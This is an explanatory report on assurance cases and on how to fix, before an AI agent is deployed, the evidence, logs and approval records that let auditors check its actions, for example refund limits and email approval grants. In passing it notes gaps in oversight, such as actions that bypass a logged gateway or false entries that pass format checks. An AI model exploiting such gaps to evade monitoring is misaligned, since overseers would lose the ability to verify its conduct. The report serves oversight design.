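# Assurance cases for AI agents: stating the required evidence before deployment and checking it against the running system

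## What an assurance case is and where it comes from

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the main claim is that the system is acceptably safe, engineers call the argument a safety case. Companies that run nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades, often because a regulator will not let them operate without one. Engineers now apply the method to AI agents, which are systems in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Some AI laboratories also write safety cases for their most capable models.

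Definitions vary a little. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, says a safety case should communicate a clear and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a particular context. He wrote "acceptably" because absolute safety is unattainable, and "context" because almost anything, even a house-brick, is dangerous if used in the wrong way. By "system" he means anything from a network of pipes to a set of operating procedures. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, use the definition in the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, which also requires the case to state its assumptions and be auditable by someone other than its author.

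### A factory press, drawn two ways

An assurance case has three parts. The claim is a statement that the system has a certain property. The evidence is what people have learned about the system from tests, inspections, analysis or experience in service. The argument is the reasoning for why that evidence is enough to support the claim, and it is the part most often missing. Kelly, who had reviewed a number of industrial safety cases, describes hundreds of pages of fault trees and failure tables with little connecting them to the safety objectives, so the reader had to guess at the reasoning.

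Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing the argument so that nobody has to guess. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), the work of a British club of safety engineers, uses a fictional factory press as its example. A "goal" in this notation is a claim, a "strategy" explains how smaller claims add up to a larger one, and a "solution" is a reference to a piece of evidence. In words, the drawing runs from top to bottom like this:

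- Goal: the press is acceptably safe to operate within the CCC Whatford plant. Context: the press design, the way people operate it, the plant.
  - Strategy: address every operating hazard on the list. Context: the list of hazards.
    - Goal: the design sufficiently reduces the hazard of the drive machinery trapping an operator's hands.
      - Goal: a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts.
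        - Goal: the design of the press provides adequate protection features.
          - Solution: an inspection report.
      - Goal: the press halts safely if anyone tampers with the cage.
        - No solution yet.
    - Two more goals, for hands under the plunger and for an operator's upper body in the drive machinery.
  - Strategy: comply with every applicable safety standard and regulation.
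    - Three goals, one for each standard or regulation.

In the diagram, a goal is a rectangle, a strategy is a parallelogram and a solution is a circle. Solid-headed arrows lead from a claim to its support, and hollow-headed arrows lead to its context. SCSC forbids loops, so a goal cannot support itself, even indirectly. Context applies to everything below it, so this argument does not support any conclusion about the same press in a different factory. Authors can also attach an assumption, for example that the team has identified every credible hazard, and the rest of that branch then depends on it.

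Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, reduces each step of such an argument to a single logical form:

p₁ AND p₂ AND … AND pₙ IMPLIES c

Here c is the claim and each p is a smaller claim or an item of evidence. There is no OR, because the author expects to establish every premise. For the drive machinery, p₁ is the cage and p₂ is the automatic halt. An operator may open the cage to clear a jam, so the claim remains unsupported until p₂ is also established, however good the inspection report is. Rushby also separates deductive steps, in which true premises guarantee the conclusion, from inductive steps, in which they only make it strongly likely. He expects real assurance cases to contain inductive steps because testing cannot cover everything.

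The finished half of the press example also has a weakness. SCSC advises authors to state, directly above each piece of evidence, exactly what that evidence shows, and "adequate protection features" does not do this. An inspector can report that bolts hold the cage on all sides and that no gap is wide enough for a finger. Whether that is adequate is a judgement, which belongs higher in the argument, where a reader can see it and disagree.

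The other widely used notation, claims-arguments-evidence (CAE), comes from Adelard, a British safety consultancy. The same fragment in CAE might run:

- Claim: the drive machinery cannot trap an operator's hands.
- Argument: the machinery can trap a hand only if the hand reaches moving parts. A closed cage keeps hands out. When somebody opens the cage, the parts stop before a hand can reach them. There is no other way in.
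- Evidence: the inspection report on the cage, and a test of the automatic halt, which nobody has yet carried out.

Rushby finds CAE and GSN similar apart from their shapes and the direction of their arrows, but he notes that CAE puts more weight on the written justification and GSN more on the structure. The press example supports his point, because writing the reasoning in full sentences makes it obvious that the press must halt faster than a hand can travel from the cage door to the belts. The missing test must therefore measure stopping time, a requirement the GSN boxes leave out. Neither notation makes an argument true, and SCSC warns that a diagram only documents what its author asserts.

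### From rules to arguments

For a long time, lawmakers regulated industrial safety with rules about particular dangers. Rushby gives the example of Hartley Colliery, where in 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated underground. A new law then required every seam in a British mine to have at least two shafts or outlets. Such a rule works well against the kind of accident that prompted it but does not address hazards that no one has met before.

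In 1972 a British government committee under Lord Robens proposed making those who create a risk responsible for controlling it. Regulations would set goals, and those responsible would choose how to meet them. Nuclear operators were already writing safety cases by then, but the offshore oil industry stayed under an older system of work permits.

On 6 July 1988, an explosion in the gas compression module of Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, started a series of fires that destroyed the platform and killed 167 men. The government appointed a judge, Lord Cullen, to hold a public inquiry, and published his two-volume report, *The Public Inquiry into the Piper Alpha Disaster*, in November 1990. The report is now available from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

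The Energy Secretary, John Wakeham, summarised Lord Cullen's findings for the House of Commons (Hansard, 1990), and they suggest that inspection alone is not enough. Government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found deficiencies, and the operator, Occidental, had been successfully prosecuted over some of them. The work-permit system had already failed in an earlier accident. Lord Cullen thought that the authorities had put too little emphasis on auditing how Occidental managed safety, and that its senior managers were too easily satisfied that all was well.

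Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that regulations should require the operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations. The case should cover the company's safety management, its control of major hazards, and the means of refuge, evacuation and rescue. A new installation could not start work until the regulator had accepted its case. Most of the remaining regulations would set goals, although he expected that some detailed rules would still be necessary. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations of 1992 put several of the main recommendations into law (HSE, 1995). Under the regulations of 2005, it is an offence to operate an installation in British waters without a current case that HSE has accepted.

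Rushby describes the move to safety cases as one more step in a long process of delegating decisions to developers. Early laws specified both the hazard and the remedy. Later standards let developers choose the remedy but specified the evidence they had to produce. With a safety case, developers also choose the evidence, and they must argue explicitly that they have chosen well.

Rushby reports that reportable accidents in the British offshore industry fell by more than 75 per cent within a decade. The drop cannot be attributed to safety cases alone, because around the same time the government also brought in rules on emergency shutdown valves, provided for elected safety committees and moved offshore oversight to HSE. Safety cases can also fail badly, as Charles Haddon-Cave found in his 2009 Nimrod Review of the loss of a Royal Air Force aircraft that had one. The method still spread, and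 American regulators now ask for safety cases for infusion pumps. In New Zealand, operators of the most hazardous industrial sites need an accepted safety case, as WorkSafe New Zealand's *Safety cases* explains. The broader term "assurance case" came into use when engineers began to argue for other properties, such as security, in the same way.

The structured form of the argument has a separate history. In the late 1970s, British nuclear engineers were considering an American reactor design whose safety-critical shutdown system relied on computers, and they found no good way to fit a computer into a narrative safety case. So they began to require an argument that tied the evidence to the goals. Even then, the arguments were hard to find in the prose. Rushby quotes a 1995 complaint by Kelly and two colleagues, who had to annotate and cross-reference industrial cases to extract the reasoning.

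Engineers borrowed a better structure for these arguments from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. *The Uses of Argument* (1958) divides a practical argument into a claim, the grounds for it, a warrant that justifies the step from grounds to claim, backing for the warrant, a qualifier such as "presumably", and a rebuttal, which gives the circumstances in which the step would fail. In the press example, the grounds are what the inspector saw, the warrant is that a belt cannot catch a hand that cannot reach it, and the rebuttal is "unless somebody has taken the cage off". The evidence in CAE corresponds to Toulmin's grounds, and the argument to his warrant and backing together.

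GSN began in a project at the University of York in the early 1990s, and Kelly's doctoral thesis there, *Arguing Safety* (1998), gave it a six-step method that SCSC still teaches: identify a goal, state the basis on which it holds, choose a strategy, state the basis of the strategy, derive smaller goals, and repeat until a goal is simple enough for evidence to support it directly.

Rushby considers Toulmin's influence unfortunate. Toulmin had in mind fields such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not even agree on the premises, and he gave up logic's separation of an argument's form from its subject matter. Rushby wants assurance cases to keep that separation, so that reviewers can check the reasoning by itself and then concentrate on whether the premises are true. His objection is strongest when someone has to judge a finished case, but Toulmin's scheme has worked well enough for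 setting out who must supply what.

### Why the argument comes before the system

Engineers used to write the safety case last, after design and analysis had finished. Kelly argues for starting it at the beginning, and the British defence standards that he cites require this. The one for safety-related software calls for three formal versions:

| Version | When the team issues it | What it contains |
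|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | After defining and reviewing the requirements | Scope, main hazards, the planned line of argument and the kinds of evidence to come |
| Interim, or pre-operational | After the initial design and the first validation work | The same argument, revised to fit the detailed design |
| Operational | Just before the system enters service | The argument with complete evidence about the system as built and tested |

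Other industries require a case at different milestones. The operator of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had to present one before loading fuel, again before generating any power, and again before supplying the national grid.

The preliminary version is written before there is anything to test, and it is useful because it forces people to make decisions early. Kelly sketches one for a new car braking system, arguing that the design deals with the hazards, that it complies with law and standards, and that it improves on existing brakes. Drawing this up shows that somebody has to define "normal operation" and choose an older braking system as the baseline, without which the comparison means nothing. The customer or regulator can also object to the whole approach while it is still easy to change. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* similarly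 recommends drawing the diagram early to identify the evidence the project must develop, then writing a safety plan with the activities that will produce it.

Kelly lists the problems that tend to arise otherwise. Some teams discover late that they cannot make a satisfactory argument and have to redesign; in extreme cases, they have thrown away a finished product. Others argue as best they can for the existing design, relying on probability estimates where a different design would have had a feature that rules the accident out. Teams also forget why they made certain choices, and so lose reasons that would have strengthened the case.

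Kelly's one detailed example is the Alpha Reduction Plant at Sellafield, a British nuclear site. The designers gave a firm proposal to the safety department, which found hazards serious enough to make a convincing safety case impossible. They started again, once more left the safety case until they had a firm proposal, and ran into other serious problems. They reached an acceptable design only on the third redesign, when the design requirements included the needs of the safety case. One example can't show how common or costly such failures are, and Kelly admits that few practitioners are willing to publicise them. Still, it is plausible that writing the safety case early improves the design. If the team writes down the claim about the automatic halt while it is still designing the press, somebody will put a switch on the cage door and set aside a day to measure stopping time. If the team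 waits until after delivery, there may be no switch, and the best remaining argument may be a sign that tells operators to keep the cage shut.

### Checklists, certificates, test reports and audits

Some of the many safety documents that organisations produce are easy to mistake for assurance cases. Kelly warns that a company can have a document titled "Safety Case" and still have no safety case if the document contains no compelling argument.

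A checklist comes closest to an assurance case. DO-178C, the accepted guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software but does not explain why software that meets them is fit to fly. Rushby tried to reconstruct that explanation for the group of objectives on whether the software's high-level requirements correctly represent the requirements of the wider aircraft system. He took this to mean that the software requirements contain everything the system needs and nothing else. To support the "nothing else" part, he picked an objective on traceability. Its title suggested tracing the software requirements back to the system requirements, which was what he needed, but the text under the title seemed to describe tracing in the opposite direction. A developer could mark the objective as met in good faith on either reading. Rushby noticed the problem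 because he needed the objective to support a particular claim.

He does not dispute the record of such guidelines. He wrote that, as of 2015, investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to faulty software, as opposed to faulty requirements for it. Checklists record past experience, so they work as long as new systems resemble the old ones. Adler and Klaes argue that machine learning ends that resemblance. They point out that an auditor can check every document a safety standard requires, but the reason those documents establish safety remains implicit and may depend on safety functions being simple. The strictest level in the usual industrial standards allows a safety function to fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands, whereas they estimated in 2022 that learned models for common classification tasks got between one in ten and one in a thousand cases wrong. Models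 have improved since, and the range depends heavily on the task, but adding a few machine learning items to a checklist would not have closed a gap that large. Someone has to argue that the particular system's other safeguards make up the difference.

Certificates and test reports are easier to tell apart from a case. A certificate records a decision. When HSE accepts an offshore safety case, other people learn that the regulator found the argument good enough, but they don't see the reasoning. A test report is evidence, which belongs in the circle at the bottom of the press diagram. It shows what happened under the test conditions, and the argument has to show why those results apply to the conditions of use.

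Auditors compare what people do with what they committed to do, so they need a commitment to check against. Lord Cullen asked for both the commitment and the audits. The operator would set out its commitments in the case, then use regular audits to confirm that its staff followed the safety management system. The regulator would review those audits.

### When software acts

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. If someone asks it how to cancel a hotel booking, it answers and the person decides what to do, so a wrong answer affects the booking only if the person acts on it.

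An agent removes that human from at least some of the steps. Suppose a shop sets one up to handle complaints, and a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The model can only produce text, so it cannot look up the order or move money itself. The developers therefore provide tools, which are software functions with names like "find order", "send email" and "pay refund", and describe them in the model's input. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request, called a tool call, that gives the tool's name and details such as the order number and the refund amount of £40. A program around the model, called the harness, reads the request, runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. The model then makes another call or writes a closing message to the customer. This loop may run twice or several hundred times.

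The harness usually also writes the log, a chronological record of what the model received, which calls it made and what came back. The policy is the set of rules about what the agent may do. This shop might let it refund up to £50 unaided and require staff approval for anything higher. (Machine-learning researchers also use "policy" for the behaviour a system has learned in training.) Developers can write the policy into the model's instructions, which the model will probably follow. They can also build it into the harness or the payment service, so that a £60 refund without approval fails whatever text the model produces.

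Sending messages, deleting files and making payments all have effects outside the conversation, and often nobody can undo them. A shop can apologize for a wrong answer about a refund, but it loses the money if the agent sends a refund to the wrong account. A folder that the agent deletes without a backup cannot be recovered. Mistakes can also build on each other, because the model works from the result of its last call and there may be nobody watching to catch an error.

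An assurance case for an agent therefore has to cover more than the model. The harness, tools, permissions and policy also help determine whether money leaves the account, and all of them are part of the system in Kelly's broad sense. A model with a tool that only reads orders and the same model with a tool that pays refunds are different systems that need different arguments. Good test scores for the model are evidence about one component of the system, just as a sound motor would be evidence about one component of the press.

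Staff approval of a refund is harder to check than the safety cage on the press, which an inspector can look at directly. The refund takes a moment, and anyone who checks later can examine only what software recorded. Very often, that software is the same harness that carried out the payment.

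## Evidentiary obligations: what must be fixed before an agent is deployed

An evidentiary obligation is a duty, fixed before deployment, to produce named evidence for a named claim. The shop with the refund agent has a rule that staff approve any refund above £50. If an accountant later asks whether they approved them all, the shop can answer only from records that somebody arranged to keep before the agent paid its first refund. The shop's obligation might therefore require the payments manager to produce, for every refund above £50, the payment service's entry and an approval entry with the staff member, order, amount and time, both from systems the agent cannot write to.

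Four other things resemble an evidentiary obligation. The requirement is the rule that staff approve large refunds. A control is a mechanism that enforces it, such as a payment service that rejects a £60 refund without an approval code. An evaluation result describes what happened in a test, for example that the agent asked for approval in all 200 trial conversations. A public commitment is a promise on the shop's website that staff check large refunds. A shop can have all four and still be unable to show that anyone approved a particular £75 refund.

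Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, draws similar lines for companies that want to turn governance standards into working software. He asks them to rewrite each rule with seven fields:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

Here, a is the actor, x the kind of action, r the thing it affects, φ the condition, δ the decision (for example allow, deny or escalate), ε the evidence to produce and o the accountable owner. Koch's example is an agent that buys supplies for a company and may send purchase orders only to approved vendors. The agent (a) creates a purchase order (x) against a vendor record (r), provided the vendor is on the approved list (φ). Software allows or denies the order (δ) and signs a trace of its decision (ε), and the procurement department is the accountable owner (o). Koch calls an assurance claim without evidence "merely a promise", and the last two fields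 add the evidentiary obligation to the control described by the first five.

Evaluation results need particular care because developers often present them as conclusive. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control robots, notes that laboratory tests usually restrict the objects, the workspace and the length of the task, whereas a deployed robot encounters software updates and people who behave unexpectedly. The survey therefore ties every claim to a particular configuration, set of tasks, environment and body of evidence. The refund agent has the same problem on a smaller scale, because its 200 trial conversations involved one version of the model, one set of tools, and customers the developers had invented.

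### A claim that somebody else can check

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, define the kind of claim to which an evidentiary obligation can attach. A claim about an agent is auditable when its author has specified four things:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the required records, which an auditor must be able to obtain from named writers
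- the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" can be rejected under the definition without reading any logs. The definition includes the writers of each record because an auditor's trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it.

Most of the claims that Zhao and colleagues consider have the form "every action of this kind meets the policy". In symbols that is ∀a ∈ A: P(a), where A is the set of actions in scope and P(a) means that action a meets the policy. They allow three verdicts on such a claim:

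- Contradicted: the required records establish that at least one authentic action in A broke the policy. If the breach consists of something missing, such as an approval, the log that ought to hold it must be complete for the relevant period, because otherwise the approval may have existed and its entry been lost.
- Supported: there is evidence that the records captured every action in A, and each action conforms.
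- Undecidable: neither of these holds, and the auditor names the missing record.

Some of these verdicts are harder to reach than others. One unapproved refund contradicts the shop's claim, but a thousand approved refunds support it only if somebody can show that there were no others. The undecidable verdict is useful because, without it, the operator tends to read a gap in the records as compliance and the critic tends to read it as guilt. It also gives the operator something specific to fix.

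An auditable claim is much smaller than an assurance case. In the diagram of the factory press, it would sit just above one of the circles, where SCSC wants a plain statement of what the evidence shows. Somebody still has to argue that following the policy makes the agent acceptably safe, because the refund agent could never exceed the £50 limit and still lose the shop thousands of pounds in £49 refunds.

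Under the definition, operators fix the four elements before any verdict. An assurance case for an agent needs them fixed earlier, before deployment, because nobody can later record an approval that no system was recording at the time.

### What auditors settle before they start

The definition adapts a practice from accountancy. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information. For example, an accountant hired to check a company's statement about its environmental programmes might follow it. The standard is still in use, and IAASB (2026) has amended it to deal with outside experts, effective from 15 December 2026.

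Before accepting such a job, the accountant must check that certain preconditions are met. The criteria for judging the subject must be suitable, and the accountant must expect to be able to obtain the evidence needed for the conclusion. If a precondition is not met and the parties cannot fix the problem, the accountant must not accept the job as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. Even then, the accountant must not claim in the report to have followed the standard.

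Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Reliability is probably the hardest to achieve for claims about AI, because it requires that different practitioners in similar circumstances would reach reasonably consistent results. IAASB adds that vague descriptions of expectations do not count as criteria, so "our agent behaves responsibly" would not qualify. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, notes that criteria also help recipients of the report understand how the accountant reached the conclusion.

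In the version for agents, the policy serves as the criteria, the actions and period are the subject matter, and the records are the evidence. Two further rules in ISAE 3000 would be worth borrowing. An accountant may not agree to change the terms of an engagement without reasonable justification, and even after a justified change may not disregard evidence already obtained. A shortage of evidence is also not an acceptable reason to switch to an engagement with a lower level of assurance. These rules would be useful for agents because an operator who discovers in April that the March approvals are missing will be tempted to make a claim about April instead.

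Zhao and colleagues borrow only the structure and leave out sampling, auditor independence, and materiality, which is whether an error is big enough to matter to the people relying on the report. Leaving out materiality has the largest effect. Under their rule, one unapproved email among 50,000 contradicts the claim that a person approved every one. That is right for a claim about every email, but many firms could accept one in 50,000 and would do better to claim a rate. They would then need a different decision rule and probably a sampling plan. Accountants do not expect certainty either, and the IAASB describes evidence as ordinarily "persuasive rather than conclusive".

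### Rewriting "a person approves every external email"

In the worked example, a firm's agent reads a folder of documents, summarizes them and emails them to people. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Anyone can understand this sentence, but an auditor would not know which rule, months or records to check. Zhao and colleagues rewrite it for March 2026, one element at a time.

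The policy is P-7, version 3. Every email that leaves the firm with an attachment must be covered by a grant, a permission that an authorization server issues and records before the agent acts. The grant must name the recipient and include the attachment's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if the file does. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out, and a grant that the agent obtains on its own behalf does not count. One grant may list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve them together.

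The scope is every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address from 1 to 31 March. Three records bear on these emails, and each has a different writer:

| Record | Who writes it | Who hands it over |
|---|---|---|
| Agent log | The agent | The operator |
| Grant log | The authorization server | The identity team |
| Delivery log | The mail gateway, which every external email must pass | The IT department |

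The auditor applies the decision rule above to P-7. If the delivery log is complete for March, it lists every email sent that month, and the auditor looks for a matching grant for each. The full claim is that, throughout March, the agent emailed no attachment to anyone outside the firm except as version 3 of P-7 allows. In this example, which was constructed for teaching, one email contradicts the claim because the server held no grant for it, although somebody had clicked to confirm it in the agent's chat window.

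The new claim is much narrower than the old one. It leaves out emails without attachments, so an agent that pasted a whole contract into the body of an email would not breach P-7. A batch approval satisfies it, although the original sentence suggests that somebody looks at each email. It applies to only one month and one version of the policy. Whatever the verdict, these records will not show what the approver understood or who bears legal responsibility.

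*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) distinguishes a requirement, usually written in ordinary language, from its approved formalization, a version that somebody can check, with a declared scope and a version number. Approving a formalization records a decision but does not prove that the formalization captures the requirement. P-7 is a formalization of the firm's promise, and it does not cover the case of the pasted contract.

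An operator could exploit this by auditing the narrow claim and advertising the broad one. IAASB guards against this by treating criteria designed for a particular engagement as unsuitable if they lead to a report that misleads the intended users. The four elements of an auditable claim include no such test. Zhao and colleagues instead advise operators to put each public claim into auditable form before publishing it and to keep the completed worksheet alongside it. This would work if operators did it, because a customer could then compare the public claim with the auditable one and ask about the emails without attachments.

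### Six claims that operators commonly make

The same method applies to other claims operators make about their agents. Zhao and colleagues list six, with the minimum evidence for each and what remains unknown even when all that evidence is present.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented." | Identifiers in the run record for the model, its tool descriptions and each control, matching the versions in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the system's controls |
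| "Every external action is logged." | An entry for each action with its important details, matched in both directions against an independent record that every such action must reach | Whether an action bypassed every recorded path |
| "A person approves every external transmission." | A user-approved grant that covers each action and its details and was valid when the action ran | What the approver understood; legal responsibility |
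| "The agent follows policy P." | The policy text and version in force, applied to the records for the two claims above | Rules that depend on meaning, such as disclosing no identifying information |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." | Signatures and hash chains checked against keys and a checkpoint that another party holds; a record the agent does not write | Whether the log is tamper-proof; events that no second record covers |
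| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege." | The exact system and tool version tested; a comparison with a trivial baseline for each data source; a repeatable rerun | Whether the result carries over to a new deployment |

The claim about documentation matters because a developer can document a model thoroughly and never mention the approval gate around it. An auditor might then confirm that the shop runs the model it described without learning anything about the £50 limit.

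To check the claim that every external action is logged, reviewers should compare the agent's log with the mail gateway's log in both directions. This finds emails that the agent sent but did not record, as well as entries for emails that never left. The entries also need details such as the recipient, because "sent an email" is not enough to check P-7. But if the agent has a web browser, it might upload a document through a website form, which the mail gateway would not log.

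Whether an auditor can check "the agent follows policy P" depends on the policy. A program can compare a refund with £50, but deciding whether a summary identifies a patient takes a reader who understands it, and two careful readers may disagree. No evidence can justify the claim about logs as worded. Signatures and hash chains, which link each log entry to the one before, can expose later changes to an entry, but they do not prevent those changes and cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded.

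Over-privilege, in the last row, means that an agent has more permissions than its task needs. Zhao and colleagues illustrate it with their own benchmark of 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. A detector that combines five security rules scored 0.654 overall, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms. This is only slightly better than flagging every configuration, which scores 0.601. The combined detector's score ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 by source, but on the source where it reached 0.961, a rule that reads only the order of the declarations scored 1.000, so the high score there reflects how the data were assembled.

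It would be sensible to make the "out of reach" column a compulsory part of any claim, as *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) does. It describes an evidence claim by its property, supporting mechanism, assumptions, limitation and the threat it addresses. For example, lodging the hash of an approval record with an outside party can support the claim that the record still matches the lodged version, which existed by a certain time. It does not establish that the approval was legally valid, that the approver understood the consequences, or that there was no other discussion off the record.

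Naming the required records is not enough, because a record can exist in the right format and contain nothing useful. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, planted a single defect in each of 164 copies of three made-up decision records and ran a standard format check on them. The check rejected every copy that lacked a required field and accepted all the rest. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope, limits and route of challenge were all empty. Real records have similar gaps. Brandes examined 25 statements that online platforms had filed with an EU database to explain why they restricted content, and 18 had no free text saying why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model did the coding, which the author checked. Still, an obligation to "keep an approval record" is too weak. It should specify what each entry must contain, and someone should read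 a few of the entries. Reading will not expose a well-written false entry, and a false record also passed all of Brandes's automatic checks.

### Proof, data, authority and assumption

Once an operator knows what evidence a claim needs, there is still the question of how strong that evidence can be. Tan deals with this for engineering teams that let generative AI produce parts of a safety-critical design. Each guarantee depends on conditions, and the team labels every condition with one of four kinds of evidence:

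- Proof: a mathematical proof establishes the condition.
- Empirical validation: data support it, with some statistical uncertainty.
- Organisational authorization: a person or body with the authority to decide has made a recorded decision.
- Engineering assumption: reviews, tests or a history of use support it, but nobody has proved it.

Only a proof discharges an obligation. An obligation supported by other evidence is "satisfied with stated evidence", and that evidence stays attached so that a reader can judge it. A piece of work counts as ready when every condition has adequate evidence of a suitable kind, and AI is not used for it before then.

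The obligations behind the March email claim could be labelled in the same way. An engineer might prove that the checking program passes an email only if a grant matches its recipient and hash. The policy's adoption and the approvers' authority are organisational decisions. The firm can send emails and look for their log entries to test empirically whether the gateway logs everything that passes through it. The firm also relies on an engineering assumption, based on a review of the network, that every external email passes through the gateway.

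The firm can calculate how many tests the empirical obligation requires. If the gateway misses a share η of emails and the tests are independent, the chance that it catches all k test emails is (1 − η)ᵏ. For a miss rate of 1 per cent, this chance falls below 5 per cent at k = 299, so after 299 tests without a miss the firm can say with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is at most 1 per cent. Tan applies the same calculation to AI-produced work and finds that a limit of 0.1 per cent requires 2,995 cases. The test emails also have to resemble the ones the agent sends.

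A computer can easily send 2,995 test emails, but they provide no evidence for the engineering assumption because they all go through the gateway. A "supported" verdict on the March claim would therefore rest partly on somebody's review of the network, however good the other evidence is. Without the labels, readers could easily overlook this, because a proof and several thousand clean tests make the whole argument look solid.

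Tan also tried the scheme on a structural analysis of part of a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft wing. An AI-written program for the part's geometry passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt, and the calculated stresses were favourable. But the plan, fixed before the run, also required evidence that the results had stopped changing as the calculation's grid became finer. For some stress criteria this evidence was insufficient, so those criteria went to an engineer for judgement instead of passing. This is one study by the framework's own author, so it cannot show how other teams would behave under a deadline. It does show why the required evidence should be fixed in advance, because a team that has already seen good results has an incentive to decide that the missing evidence was unimportant.

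### Deciding where each obligation belongs

An operator also has to decide when to check each rule. Software can block a forbidden action as it happens, and an auditor can look for it a month later. Sometimes neither is possible, and the developers have to deal with the risk in the design. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, propose four questions for sorting rules, based on a review of 24 sources:

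- Observability: can the system see the relevant event before or at the moment of action?
- Decidability: is the rule clear enough for software to apply?
- Timeliness: can somebody or something intervene early enough to reduce the risk without defeating the task?
- Attestability: if enforcement is imperfect, can people still reconstruct the evidence afterwards?

With O, D, T and A standing for a yes to each question, the main part of the test is:

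O AND D AND T → enforce at runtime

A AND NOT (O AND D AND T) → check afterwards

They apply it to the same sort of purchasing agent that Koch uses. The rule that only approved vendors may receive purchase orders should be enforced at runtime, because the software has the vendor's name before it sends the order and can check it against a list in time to stop the order.

The rule that people must be able to attribute and replay every action that changes something applies mainly to later checking. The system must keep records as it runs, but people can only tell whether those records are good enough by trying to reconstruct what happened.

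Rules about events that the operator can neither see at the time nor reconstruct later belong in the design. Suppose the company does not want its model provider to train on its supplier contracts. Any training would happen on the provider's computers, so the company has to choose a provider that won't train on the contracts, or keep them away from the model. Koch and Wellbrock also assign part of the rule on system access to design: an agent that should use only purchasing systems should receive credentials for nothing else. This simplifies the remaining runtime checks.

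They put rules that depend on human judgement in another class. One example is that supplier rankings should be fair and open to challenge. People disagree about what is fair, and turning the rule into a formula would mostly hide the disagreement. They recommend periodic audits and human review for such rules. In their view, a rule like this is misplaced rather than defective when someone tries to enforce it at runtime.

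Answering the four questions takes judgement, and Koch and Wellbrock say that nobody has yet tested whether different assessors would sort the same rules in the same way. The first line of the test is also incomplete if used as a recipe, because a rule can qualify for runtime enforcement without being attestable. A company could therefore install a block that works and have no evidence to show an auditor. One of their examples comes close to this. The agent pauses for approval and receives it, but the record does not tie the approval to a person or to the state of the system at that moment, so nobody can demonstrate that the purchase was fine, even if it was. An assurance case should therefore require runtime rules to be attestable too.

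P-7 meets all four conditions. The mail gateway handles each email before delivery, a program can compare the recipient and hash with the grants, and both the gateway and the authorization server keep logs. The firm in the example nevertheless delivers the email and leaves the comparison to an auditor. Zhao and colleagues recommend checking the grant at the gateway before delivery, which would have stopped the unapproved email. The firm would still need both logs, because a misconfigured gateway will deliver unapproved emails without reporting an error.

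## Auditability: the records a deployed agent must leave

The firm's two logs are useful only if an auditor can work out from them what the agent did in March. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal of being able to determine whether the system complied with policy and to assign responsibility if it did not. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened, checking it against the policy and assigning responsibility, as an accountant would when looking into a £75 refund by the shop.

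The data engineers already collect about running software does not by itself make an agent auditable. Observability is the ability to see what a system is doing, usually through traces and dashboards that help engineers find faults. A dashboard might show that the refund tool ran 312 times on Tuesday but not who approved the £75 refund. Monitoring means watching for trouble while there is still time to act. A monitor that blocks an unapproved refund saves the shop money, but somebody may still ask why it blocked one refund and let another through. Alignment is the model's tendency to do what people want. As Nian and colleagues point out, many failures come from tools, outside services and human approvals, and even a perfectly aligned model is unauditable if the system around it keeps poor records.

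### Five questions about one refund

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict that an auditor should be able to reach about a single action:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

For the £75 refund, with the shop's £50 rule as the policy, the verdict might be:

- s, the action: the agent refunded £75 to the customer's card for a broken kettle.
- c, the context: this was a retry, after the payment service had rejected an attempt without approval.
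- ν, the result under the policy: it complied, because a member of staff approved the refund before the retry.
- r, the responsible component or chain: the payment service acted for the agent, which acted on the customer's complaint with the staff member's approval.
- σ, the integrity guarantee: the payment service signed its entries.

Each element depends on a different property of the records, which gives five dimensions of auditability with two metrics each.

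| Dimension | Auditor's question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage rate (ACR): share of policy-relevant actions with any entry. Record fidelity (RF): average share of the necessary details in those entries |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Lifecycle phase coverage (LPC): share of phases visible in the records. Gap burden (GB): steps, or time, in the missing phases |
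| Policy checkability | Can anyone decide whether it complied? | Structural policy decidability rate (SPDR): share of policies that the records can decide. Audit detection latency: time from a breach until the records reveal it |
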